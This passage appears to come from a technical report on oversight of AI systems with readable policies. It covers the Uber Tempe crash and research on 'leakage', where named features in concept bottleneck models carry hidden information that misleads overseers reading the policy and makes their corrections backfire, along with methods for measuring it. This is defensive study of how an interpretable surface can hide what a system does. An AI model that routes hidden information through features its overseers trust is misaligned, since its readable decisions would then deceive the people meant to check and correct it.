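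They then searched the model's range of plausible errors for those that would lead a planner into a collision within three seconds. With typical errors for a detector called BEVFormer, the planned path led to a collision in 3.36% of scenes. With the worst errors found, the figure was 6.20%, an increase of 85%. For the other two detectors, the increases were 65% and 75%. The harmful errors were no larger overall than the detector's own, so the harm came from their arrangement.

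The planner was a neural network trained to imitate human drivers, and it planned paths that led to collisions in over 3% of scenes even with the detector's real output. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about a well-designed readable policy. But the method needs only a way to generate plausible estimates and a policy to feed them to, so an overseer could also apply it to a set of rules.

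### From error rates to collision rates

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) offers a simple way to estimate how often a vehicle will crash, based on its perception errors. It multiplies the rate of errors that could cause a collision with serious injuries by the share of time the vehicle spends in situations where such an error would cause a crash.

One estimate of how often a severe perception miss could lead to a collision on motorways uses 150 hours of German traffic filmed by drones. A situation counted as dangerous if the car ahead was braking, or was slower and close enough to reach within five seconds. Such situations made up 30.8% of driving time at 80–100 km/h, 17.6% at 100–130 km/h and 11.5% at 130–180 km/h. The average, weighted by the time spent at each speed, is 19.9%, so about one severe miss in five could lead to a collision.

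By this calculation, a car can have at most one severe miss every 20,000 hours if it is to have no more than one severe collision in 100,000 hours, roughly the human rate on German motorways. A car ten times safer can have at most one severe miss every 200,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues also applied the model to an academic detector that used laser scans. In 1.4 hours of recordings, the detector had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total, which gives an estimated 0.4 hours between severe collisions. The researchers expect commercial systems with several kinds of sensor to do far better.

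The estimate treats each frame as a separate error. If each of the three misses counts as one error, the same calculation gives 2.3 hours instead of 0.4. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring duration is a weakness, since one miss of 500 frames is very different from 100 misses of five frames.

Multiplying the miss rate by the share of dangerous time also assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. If heavy rain both hides the car ahead and makes sudden braking more likely, the true collision rate is higher than the product. The share of dangerous time comes from human traffic, but it depends partly on the policy, because a car that keeps a longer distance spends less time in danger. An overseer can read that distance in the policy but has to measure the miss rate.

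### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a Volvo SUV, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was driving itself at about 20 m/s, the same speed as the car in the braking example. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct how its explicit planning rules had processed changing classifications.

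The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and predicted its path from that class and its previous positions. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's previous positions. It treated "other" objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path.

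| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
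| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her throughout. But each time the software relabeled her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways, so it did not place her in the SUV's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

The software then suppressed braking for one second, as it did whenever it would need to brake harder than 7 m/s² or build up braking force too abruptly. This rule was meant to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. After that second, the software would brake fully only if it could still avoid the collision. It could not, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

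Under its own braking limits, the SUV needed about 42 m to stop from 20 m/s, the distance it covers in just over two seconds at that speed. It was still 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact. A correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after detection would have left enough room to stop.

An inspector could have found some of these faults by reading the rules. NTSB found that the design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had deliberately chosen not to have the system brake just to soften a collision. The rule that discarded previous positions is harder to judge from its text. It does little harm if classifications are stable but can hide a moving person if they keep changing, so the inspector would need to know how the perception module behaves. Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times, but that experience had not settled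 the matter either.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes, and to brake even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Both changes make the system less sensitive to wrong labels without making the labels more accurate.

Volvo's emergency braking system could have been another defence, but Uber's software had switched it off. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* gives the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road. The operator had been looking down at her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

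More recent NTSB findings concern different faults, in the design around perception and in how people use the system. After a fatal crash in Philadelphia involving Ford's hands-free driving system, the agency blamed an impaired and probably distracted driver. It also criticised Ford for combining speed control and driver assistance in a way that let the car travel about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

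NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a vehicle with an automated driving system that illegally passed a stopped school bus in Texas on 12 January 2026. An outside observer of such an incident cannot tell whether the perception module missed the bus's signals or the policy mishandled them. Only a record of the feature estimates can show which happened, as Uber's data did in Tempe. NTSB's report on Ford's system (2026) lists the lack of federal requirements for data recording in partly automated vehicles as a safety issue.

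## How a named feature comes to carry hidden information

A record of the feature estimates shows investigators what the policy received, but they can interpret it only if each estimate measures what its name suggests. Researchers use the term "leakage" for any information in an estimate beyond what its name suggests. Leakage usually makes the system's answers more accurate, so training tends to produce it and accuracy tests do not expose it. Two groups first demonstrated it in 2021, using image classifiers and small artificial tasks.

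### Three ways to train the two parts

To train such a system, engineers need examples that pair an input x with the true features z and the correct output y. In the knee data these are the x-ray, the radiologists' findings and the severity grade. Let C(ẑ, z) be the loss that measures errors in the features, and T(a, y) the loss that measures errors in the output. Koh and colleagues define three training modes, with each sum running over all the training examples:

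| Mode | The perception module g minimises | The policy π minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ C(g(x), z) | Σ T(π(z), y) |
| Sequential | Σ C(g(x), z) | Σ T(π(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | Σ [T(π(g(x)), y) + λ C(g(x), z)] | The same sum, at the same time |

Under independent training, the policy learns from the true features and receives the module's estimates only once the system is in use. Under sequential training, the policy learns from those estimates, so it can adapt to the module's typical errors. Both methods train the module only to predict the features.

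Joint training also adjusts the module to reduce errors in the final output. The number λ sets how much weight training gives to accurate features. As λ approaches zero, the system becomes an ordinary network with no named features, and as λ grows large, it approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds, choosing the values that gave the most accurate output while the features stayed accurate.

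Joint training rewards leakage because it can lower the policy's loss by much more than it raises the feature loss. Suppose a yes/no concept is true of every image in a set, but half the images need the output 1 and half need 0. If the module reports 0.99 for all of them, the policy can only guess, and its logarithmic loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, per image. If the module instead reports 0.99 when the output should be 1 and 0.90 when it should be 0, the policy can tell the two groups apart, and its loss can fall almost to zero. The average feature loss rises by only 0.048. Weighted by λ = 1, that adds a penalty of 0.048 in exchange for a reduction of up to 0.69 in the policy's loss. At λ = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.0005. Both scores are far above 0.5, so a test that counts correct yes/no answers would still find the module perfectly accurate.

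The bird results fit this account. The model misidentified 19.9% of birds after joint training, compared with 24.3% after sequential training, while its error rate on the attributes was only slightly lower, at 3.1% compared with 3.4%. The slightly better attributes may explain part of the gain. Koh and colleagues describe the flexibility of joint training as an advantage because it can refine the model's version of a concept to improve its predictions.

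*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the feature loss. The loss trains each score to predict its concept but does not stop the score from containing other information. In the worst case, a single real-valued score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

The same incentive could affect the braking car. On a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so braking at 30 m is too late. If engineers trained the module partly on whether the car stops in time, it could learn to report 30 m when the road looks wet and the true gap is 42 m. The car would then stop safely, but the number labelled "gap" would be 12 m too low on wet roads. If an overseer later noticed that the rule ignores rain and raised its wet-road threshold to 45 m, the car would brake at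 a true gap of 57 m.

### One finding in place of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training the knee model with only one finding at a time, for each of the ten findings and in all three modes. They also trained a predictor that received the radiologists' true value for the same finding. If a score contains information only about its finding, a model that uses the score should do no better than this predictor. The table gives the typical error in the grade, averaged over five training runs.

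| Source of the findings | One finding (lowest to highest error) | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

With one finding, the joint model was almost as accurate as with ten, and its error was close to the 0.441 of Koh and colleagues' ordinary network. The choice of finding hardly mattered. The true value of the tenth finding was among the least useful for predicting the grade, with an error of 0.80, yet the joint model built on that finding had the lowest error of all, 0.44. The score named after that finding evidently carried a good estimate of the grade.

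With all ten findings, the predictor given true values outperforms the network by 0.16 to 0.42. Radiologists use these findings to assign the grade, so together they nearly determine it, and the network reads them imperfectly from the image. This comparison cannot rule out leakage, because a model can leak and still do worse than a predictor with perfect information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond the best that true concepts allow, and by that definition the full knee model would show none.

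Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that sequential and independent models perform about as well as the true values, since their training does not reward including the grade in the scores. But the sequential model did slightly better than the true value for nine of the ten findings and equalled it for the other. Part of that advantage may be legitimate, because radiologists record each finding as a whole number, and a score of 1.6 can describe a borderline bone spur more precisely than 1 or 2. However, scores can also carry unrelated information, even when the module has never been trained on the final output.

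### Scores from a module that never saw the task

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were always false. They trained the perception module on these two concepts alone, then froze it and trained a second network to predict odd or even from the module's two scores.

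The second network reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, since there were equal numbers of odd and even digits. The module had learned to output "no" for every digit, but some outputs were closer to "yes" than others, and these differences varied with the shape of the digit.

The geometry is easiest to see in a module with a single layer, whose score is σ(kδ). Here δ is the input's distance from the surface that separates "yes" from "no", negative on the "no" side. The constant k sets how sharply the score changes, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A yes/no answer gives only the side of the surface the input is on. The score also gives the distance, and inputs that differ in other respects often lie at different distances. In the digit images, each score correlated strongly (−0.72 and −0.67) with position along the direction in which the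 images varied most. That position alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reduces the effect to four clusters of points on a plane, centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is false for the lower two clusters and true for the upper two. The correct outputs, from bottom to top, are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so knowing whether the concept is true does not help predict the output. By symmetry, the best line for separating true from false is at height zero. A logistic score with slope k = 1 is 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88 at the four centres. A policy that outputs 1 for scores between 0.2 and 0.5, or above 0.8, is right at every centre.

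In Lockhart and colleagues' experiment, the points were scattered around the centres, and the scores predicted the output with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 49.5% for yes/no answers. They then made the concept false for every point, as with the missing digits. The dividing line moved beyond all the data, but the points still lay at different distances from it. Accuracy was 98.1% with scores and 47.4% with yes/no answers.

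They also repeated the odd-or-even test with 3 and 4 as the missing digits. Accuracy was 67.3% with scores and 50.5% with yes/no answers. When they put the missing digits back, accuracy with yes/no answers was 59.6%. This is close to the 60% expected if all ten digits are equally common, because the answers settle the question for two digits and leave a guess for the other eight (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). Accuracy with scores was 64.2%, so some leakage remained when the concepts were useful.

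This kind of leakage can be visible in a readable policy. A decision tree that separates the four clusters would have to split the same score at about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A reader could see that only the split at 0.5 concerns whether the concept is true and ask what the other two are for. Under joint training, though, the module adapts its scores to the policy it feeds, so the policy may not need unusual thresholds.

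In another artificial task built by Mahinpei and colleagues, the true values of three mutually exclusive concepts predicted the output with 74.5% accuracy. The perception module identified the concepts with 87.0% accuracy, yet the module and the output network together reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the raw inputs. The module had only slightly distorted the original data, and the output network could still find the task's boundary in the module's output. When the researchers changed the module's last layer to keep its scores between 0 and 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. The amount of leakage thus depended on a design choice unrelated to what the concepts mean.

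Even meaningless concepts can leak information about an image. In a further test on the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random dividing surfaces through the space of images and used the side an image fell on as a concept. Ten such concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 73.3% accuracy from yes/no answers and 82.7% from scores. A hundred concepts raised these figures to 78.3% and 92.4%. The more concepts a system has, the more its combined scores can reveal about the image.

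A score that predicts an outcome well is therefore only weak evidence that its named concept matters. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that a score labelled "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease well even in a dataset where tremors and the disease are barely related. Newer designs that take their scores from pretrained models of images and text have the same weakness. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) notes that the internal representations of those models encode far more than the named concepts, and that a linear layer on top may use this extra information.

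### A vote with one voter missing

Leakage can contribute more when the named features leave out something the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent random numbers, p, q and r, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The correct answer is yes if at least two are positive. The network receives seven inputs computed from these numbers, such as sin(p) + p and the sum of their squares. The concepts are "p is positive", "q is positive" and "r is positive". To test the effect of a missing concept, they trained a model with only the first two.

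The researchers measured performance by AUC, which is the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best AUC possible from the true signs of p and q follows from counting:

- If both are positive, the answer is always yes. If neither is, it is always no. If exactly one is, r decides.
- Half of all "yes" cases therefore have two positives and half have one. Half of all "no" cases have one positive and half have none.
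- A "yes" case with two positives outranks every "no" case. A "yes" case with one positive outranks the "no" cases with none and ties with those that have one, so it scores ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.75.
- The AUC is the average of 1 and 0.75, which is 0.875.

A network trained on the true signs of p and q reached an accuracy of exactly 75%, which is the highest possible because half the cases are certain and the other half are coin tosses. Mahinpei and colleagues incorrectly put the maximum at about 83%.

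The joint model with two concept scores reached an AUC of 0.999, so information about r must have passed through the scores named after p and q. Each score identified its own concept well, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, but also predicted the sign of r with an AUC of about 0.75.

An AUC as modest as 0.75 is compatible with a complete leak. Suppose a score ranks cases first by the sign of p and then, among cases where p has the same sign, by the sign of r. In a pair of cases where r is positive in one and negative in the other, p has the same sign in both half the time, and the score ranks them correctly. The other half of the time, p decides the order, which is right half the time. The AUC is then ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.75, although anyone who knows the code can recover the sign of r every time.

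A simple code of this kind solves the whole task. Let each score be 0.1 if its own concept is false and r is negative, 0.2 if its concept is false and r is positive, 0.8 if its concept is true and r is negative, and 0.9 if its concept is true and r is positive. The policy answers yes if the two scores add up to more than 1. The sums are:

| How many of p and q are positive | r negative | r positive |
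|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| One | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Both | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The policy is right in all six cases. This code is only an illustration, and the trained network may not have used it, but it shows the problem an overseer faces. Although the policy is very easy to read, anyone who takes the scores as 1 for true and 0 for false will conclude that the answer is yes only when p and q are both positive. In a quarter of all cases, when exactly one of them is positive and r is too, they will predict no but the system will answer yes. This is hidden misalignment, even though every concept's score is on the correct side of one half.

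Correcting the features can then make the output worse. Suppose p is positive and q and r are negative. The scores are 0.8 and 0.1, and the policy correctly answers no. A person who confirms that p is positive and sets its score to 1 raises the sum to 1.1, and the policy then wrongly answers yes. Replacing both scores with their true values in every case would cut accuracy from 100% to 75%.

Named features in real classifiers may carry hidden information. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that replacing predicted concepts with true ones generally helped most after independent training. But on SkinCon, a dataset of skin images, replacement increased errors after sequential or joint training. The paper lists leakage and a limited set of concepts as possible causes.

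Leakage also distorts the apparent importance of each concept. In the three-number task, the trained policy gave p more weight than a policy based on the true concepts would. Margeloiu and colleagues checked the bird classifier for the same distortion by comparing each attribute's influence on the predicted species with its influence in a model that used true attributes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the sequential model scored 0.47 and the joint model 0.24. Someone using the joint model to learn which attributes identify a species would mostly be misled.

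### Spare dimensions and decorrelation

One natural remedy is to add an unlabelled score to hold the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues added one to the two-concept model, hoping that training would put r there and keep it out of the two labelled scores. The labelled scores still predicted r, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, down from about 0.75.

The unlabelled score predicted r with an average AUC of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4 across runs. An AUC near zero means the score tracks r in reverse, so it may have captured r in some runs and not in others. In some runs it also carried information about p and q. The joint loss does not reward keeping the information in one score, because the policy can use it equally well in any of them. Even with all three concepts labelled, each score predicted the other two concepts with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, where clean scores would give 0.5.

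Designers still use unlabelled pathways because few concept lists are complete. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) call an unconstrained pathway "leak-prone" in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. They add that it can weaken corrections, since a person who changes a named concept often leaves the unlabelled values as they were.

Another remedy is to force the scores to be uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, an existing method that removes correlations between a network's internal dimensions and rotates them so that chosen dimensions line up with chosen concepts. The task was to recognise digits below 4 among images of the digits 1 to 6. They aligned one dimension with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left "is a 3" without a label.

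Most training runs aligned only one of the two concepts well, so the researchers examined a run that had passed all the method's purity checks. They gave a separate network the output of just one dimension and trained it to recognise each concept. It identified any of the three concepts from any dimension with over 95% accuracy.

One reason a named feature can carry hidden information is that uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. If a number t is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then t and t² have zero correlation, but t determines t² completely. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) points out that whitening and a related penalty on correlations remove only linear relationships.

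The other reason is that each dimension was a small grid of numbers, while the purity checks used only one summary value from each grid. This makes the 95% figure somewhat unfair to the method, because this network's last layer received only one averaged value per dimension. But that layer's weights were also misleading. The digits 1 and 2 matter equally in deciding whether a digit is below 4, yet the weight on the first dimension was 0.874 and on the second 0.056. Someone reading the weights would think being a 1 counts about 16 times as much as being a 2.

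### Agents trained by reward

These experiments all used classifiers trained on correct answers. Leakage can help a controller or game-playing agent trained by reward at least as much, because a few named features rarely describe everything that matters for its future reward. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured leakage in such a system. Recent leakage scores, such as those in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), are for supervised classifiers.

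The closest measurement comes from an older paper. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trained teams of agents to play games using named concepts, such as their teammates' positions and orientations. The training objective combined reward with λ times a concept loss, as in joint training. To test for leakage, it replaced every concept estimate with its true value at every step of a game called Clean Up. Reward fell only slightly across 100 test games for each of five trained versions, so any hidden information contributed little. In a separate cooking game, agents earned about the same reward whether or not the reward signal could adjust the perception module.

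This result is reassuring, but the conditions were favourable. The agents could match the reward of ordinary agents while using only their concepts, which suggests that the list left out little of importance. In the three-number task, the strong leak appeared when the list was incomplete. Designers may still choose a low λ, which penalises leakage only lightly, because a high one can reduce reward. In the same work, agents matched ordinary ones when λ was 0.5 or less, did worse above 0.75, and in most of the games earned nothing once it reached 5.

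*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) offers more recent evidence, though it did not measure leakage. Its agents play Atari games using readable rules such as "move right if left of a ladder". A small network learns what each relation means, partly from reward and partly from a generic definition written by a language model. In a simplified version of Kangaroo, agents averaged 910 to 1,112 points when they used the generic definitions unchanged and 3,540 to 3,625 when they could adapt them.

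Much of that adaptation was legitimate. To be useful in this game, "left of a ladder" has to mean left of it and on the same floor. But in some runs the relation "on ladder" became biased towards the top floor, even for ladders lower down. Shindo and colleagues think the large reward for reaching the top probably caused this. Such faults typically arose when they gave the generic definition too little weight, as the calculation with λ would suggest. These networks took only the relative position of two objects as input, so they could leak little else, whereas a module that takes in the whole image could leak far more.

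Other recent work on reward-trained agents tests whether concepts affect actions, not whether they carry hidden information. In *Prism* (2026), overriding the concept assigned to a game position changed the agent's move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. This shows that the agent uses its concepts, but a leaky score would pass the same test, because changing the score also changes any hidden information it carries.

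A better choice of concepts could reduce the incentive to leak. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) selects concepts so that, as far as possible, states with the same concept values call for the same action. If the selected concepts achieved this perfectly, hidden information could not improve the choice of action. Researchers could measure how much real agents leak by adapting the one-finding test from the knee x-rays. They would train an agent on a single named feature and compare its reward with that of an agent given the feature's true value.

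## Measuring leakage and deciding how much to remove

The one-finding test on the knee x-rays detects leakage by comparing the accuracy of predictions made from the scores with the accuracy of predictions made from the true values. Newer measures make a similar comparison in bits of information, so researchers can rank models and identify which concepts leak. What to do about a leak is more contentious. Removing leakage makes the system less accurate if the list of concepts omits something the task needs, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should often keep some of it.

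### Two forms of leakage

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If Y is the correct output, usually called the label, and p(y) is the probability of each possible label, the entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between Y and some other quantity A is the average drop in uncertainty about Y for someone who learns A:

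I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, which is one of the features in z, and let Ĉᵢ be its score, which is one of the estimates in ẑ. Leakage then takes two forms:

- **Concepts-task leakage:** the score tells more about the label than the true concept does, I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).
- **Interconcept leakage:** the score tells more about another concept than the true concept does, I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

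*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates leakage with a tumour's grade, which is how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage, which is how far it has spread. The two are correlated, so even a perfect score for grade carries some information about stage. The score leaks only if it carries more information about stage than the true grade would.

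The vote with one voter missing, where the answer is yes if at least two of p, q and r are positive, shows how to calculate this. In the simple code described earlier, the score for p reveals the signs of p and r, and the score for q reveals the signs of q and r. Someone who knows only that p is positive gives "yes" a chance of ¾. Their uncertainty about the answer falls from 1 bit to 0.81, so the true concept provides 0.19 bits. Someone who can decode the score for p also knows the sign of r. The answer is settled if p and r have the same sign and is a coin toss otherwise, so the score provides 0.5 bits. The concepts-task leakage is the difference, 0.31 bits. There is no interconcept leakage, because the score for p contains no information about q.

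### Four ways to measure it

Parisini and colleagues turn the first definition into a concepts-task leakage score, or CTL:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

Dividing by the entropy of the label keeps the score between 0 and 1, and averaging over the concepts gives a figure for the whole model. The interconcept score, ICL, compares pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

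This formula uses the other concept's score, Ĉⱼ, where the definition uses its true value, Cⱼ. The difference matters in the vote, where both scores contain the sign of r. They share 1 of their 2 bits, so ICL is 0.5, even though neither score contains information about the other's named concept. A high ICL can mean that two scores share some third, unnamed quantity.

Because CTL measures one score at a time, it can miss information that only a combination of scores reveals. Suppose the last decimal digit of one score is odd or even with no apparent pattern, and the last digit of another score has the same parity if and only if r is positive. Someone could then tell whether r is positive by comparing the two digits, but not from either one alone.

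Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this gap by taking all the concepts together. They measure how much the scores tell about the label to someone who already knows every true concept value:

I(Y; ẑ | z) = H(Y | z) − H(Y | ẑ, z)

In the vote, p and q determine Y in half of all cases and leave it at 50/50 odds in the other half, so H(Y | z) is 0.5 bits. The scores remove all of that uncertainty, so the leak is 0.5 bits.

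To estimate the two entropies, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores. If the second classifier is weak, the method misses leakage. If the first is weak, the difference between the two entropies suggests leakage that isn't there. The researchers tested the method on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true level, most reliably with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Some estimates in the smallest tests were negative, although true mutual information cannot be.

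The LEAK score uses accuracy instead of entropy. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, calculate it as follows:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the true value of the first concept, and another to predict it from that concept's score.
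3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's. (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.)
4. Repeat with the first two concepts, the first three and so on, and average the differences, counting negative ones as zero.
5. Divide by 1 minus the average F1 for the true values, so that the maximum is 1.

Concepts that barely correlate with the label should predict it badly, so a good prediction from their scores suggests a leak. Suppose that in the vote, the true values give an F1 of 0.75 with either one or two concepts, while the scores give 0.75 with one concept and 1.0 with two. The differences are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125, and dividing by 0.25 gives a LEAK of 0.5.

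Decision trees can show an overseer where the leaked information enters. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) first trains a tree on the true yes/no concepts. It then tries to extend each leaf with the module's scores for the concepts on the path to that leaf, keeping the same minimum number of examples per leaf. The true concepts could not split the leaf further, so a new split must use something else in the scores. The resulting drop in entropy, called the information gain, measures the leak.

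In the vote, the tree has two leaves where p and q have opposite signs, and half the answers in each are yes. Splitting these leaves on a score at 0.15 or 0.85 separates the yes answers from the no answers perfectly, for a gain of 1 bit. These leaves hold half the cases, so the average gain over all cases is 0.5 bits, the same value as Makonnen and colleagues' measure gives.

In one real example, the available concepts could not distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extended tree separated them by whether the module gave "solid breast pattern" a probability above or below 70%. A reader can see this rule and decide whether to accept it.

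| Measure | What it needs | Result for the vote |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | True concepts and labels | 0.31 |
| ICL | True concepts | 0.5 |
| Makonnen and colleagues' measure | True concepts, labels and two well-calibrated classifiers | 0.5 bits |
| LEAK | True concepts, labels and a series of linear classifiers | 0.5 |
| Tree inspection | True concepts, labels and a decision tree as the policy | 1 bit in each of two leaves |

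All of these measures require the true concept values, so engineers can use them to test for leakage on labelled data but not to detect it while the system runs.

### Predicting what interventions will do

Correcting a feature may erase leaked information that the policy relies on. Parisini and colleagues measure this harm by replacing every feature's score with its true value, then subtracting the resulting accuracy from that of a policy trained on the true values.

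Two of their models for classifying images of coloured 3D shapes predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the true concept values replaced the predicted scores, the first model still labelled every image correctly, but the second model's accuracy fell to about 33%. The models were trained identically except for λ, the weight on concept accuracy, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. CTL and ICL were both higher for the second model, so they showed a problem that the original accuracy figures did not.

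Across six artificial datasets, with 60 or 70 trained models each, the correlation between CTL and the harm from interventions ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, so CTL accounts for between 29% and 71% of the variation in harm. It outperformed an older measure, the oracle impurity score, on all six datasets. ICL's correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.86, but it did worse than the older measure on three of the six datasets, which makes it less convincing than CTL.

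There is less evidence for the other measures. Makonnen and colleagues compared their measure with leakage they had put into the data, and Debole and colleagues compared LEAK with other quality scores. Ragkousis and Parbhoo report how much accuracy the extra splits add, which is weak evidence of what happens when a person changes a concept.

The intervention test can miss harm too. In the vote, correcting both scores cuts accuracy to 75%, but no policy can do better with only p and q, so the measured harm is zero. The test attributes the whole loss to the missing concept, even though the uncorrected scores had hidden the fact that a concept was missing.

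### Concepts represented by vectors

Concept embedding models give the policy a vector for each concept instead of a single score. For each image, the perception module produces two vectors per concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a probability m that the concept is present. The policy receives the mixture

m · v⁺ + (1 − m) · v⁻

A person intervenes by setting m to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. But the module computed both vectors from the image, so either can contain any amount of other information, which the intervention does not remove.

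Parisini and colleagues trained such models on three artificial datasets, varying λ and the rate of random interventions during training, and found leakage at every setting. The vectors for a yes/no concept should form two clusters, but they also clustered by label. Raising λ made each vector more informative about the other concepts, even though the true concepts were almost unrelated. In ordinary bottleneck models, by contrast, a higher λ usually reduces leakage.

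This evidence is less exact than a CTL score. Mutual information estimates have different biases for vectors than for single numbers, so Parisini and colleagues could not subtract a baseline for the true concepts. But they also cite the original 2022 experiments with concept embedding models, where removing up to 90% of the bird attributes left accuracy almost unchanged. The vectors must have carried most of the information that the missing attributes would have provided.

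### When a vision-language model supplies the labels

Concept labels from experts are expensive, so many designers now use labels from vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together. A designer lists the concepts in words, and the model predicts which of them apply to each training image.

Debole and colleagues compared model-generated labels with human ones on three datasets. On birds, Grounding DINO had an average precision of 97% and recall of 90%. On celebrity faces, the best model, LLaVA, reached 69% and 67%. On artificial 3D shapes, the best was CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, with 32% and 30%. They suspect the scores on the shapes were low because the artificial images were too unlike the models' training data.

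They then trained bottleneck models on the labels and calculated LEAK:

| Source of concept labels | 3D shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, two designs | 0.64 and 0.81 | 0.42 and 0.53 | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Several of the low LEAK values are misleading. On 3D shapes, the models trained with LLaVA and Grounding DINO labels had F1 scores of only 0.54 and 0.52 on a yes/no task. If a model's scores contain little information about the label, they cannot leak much about it, and Debole and colleagues warn that LEAK favours inaccurate models for this reason.

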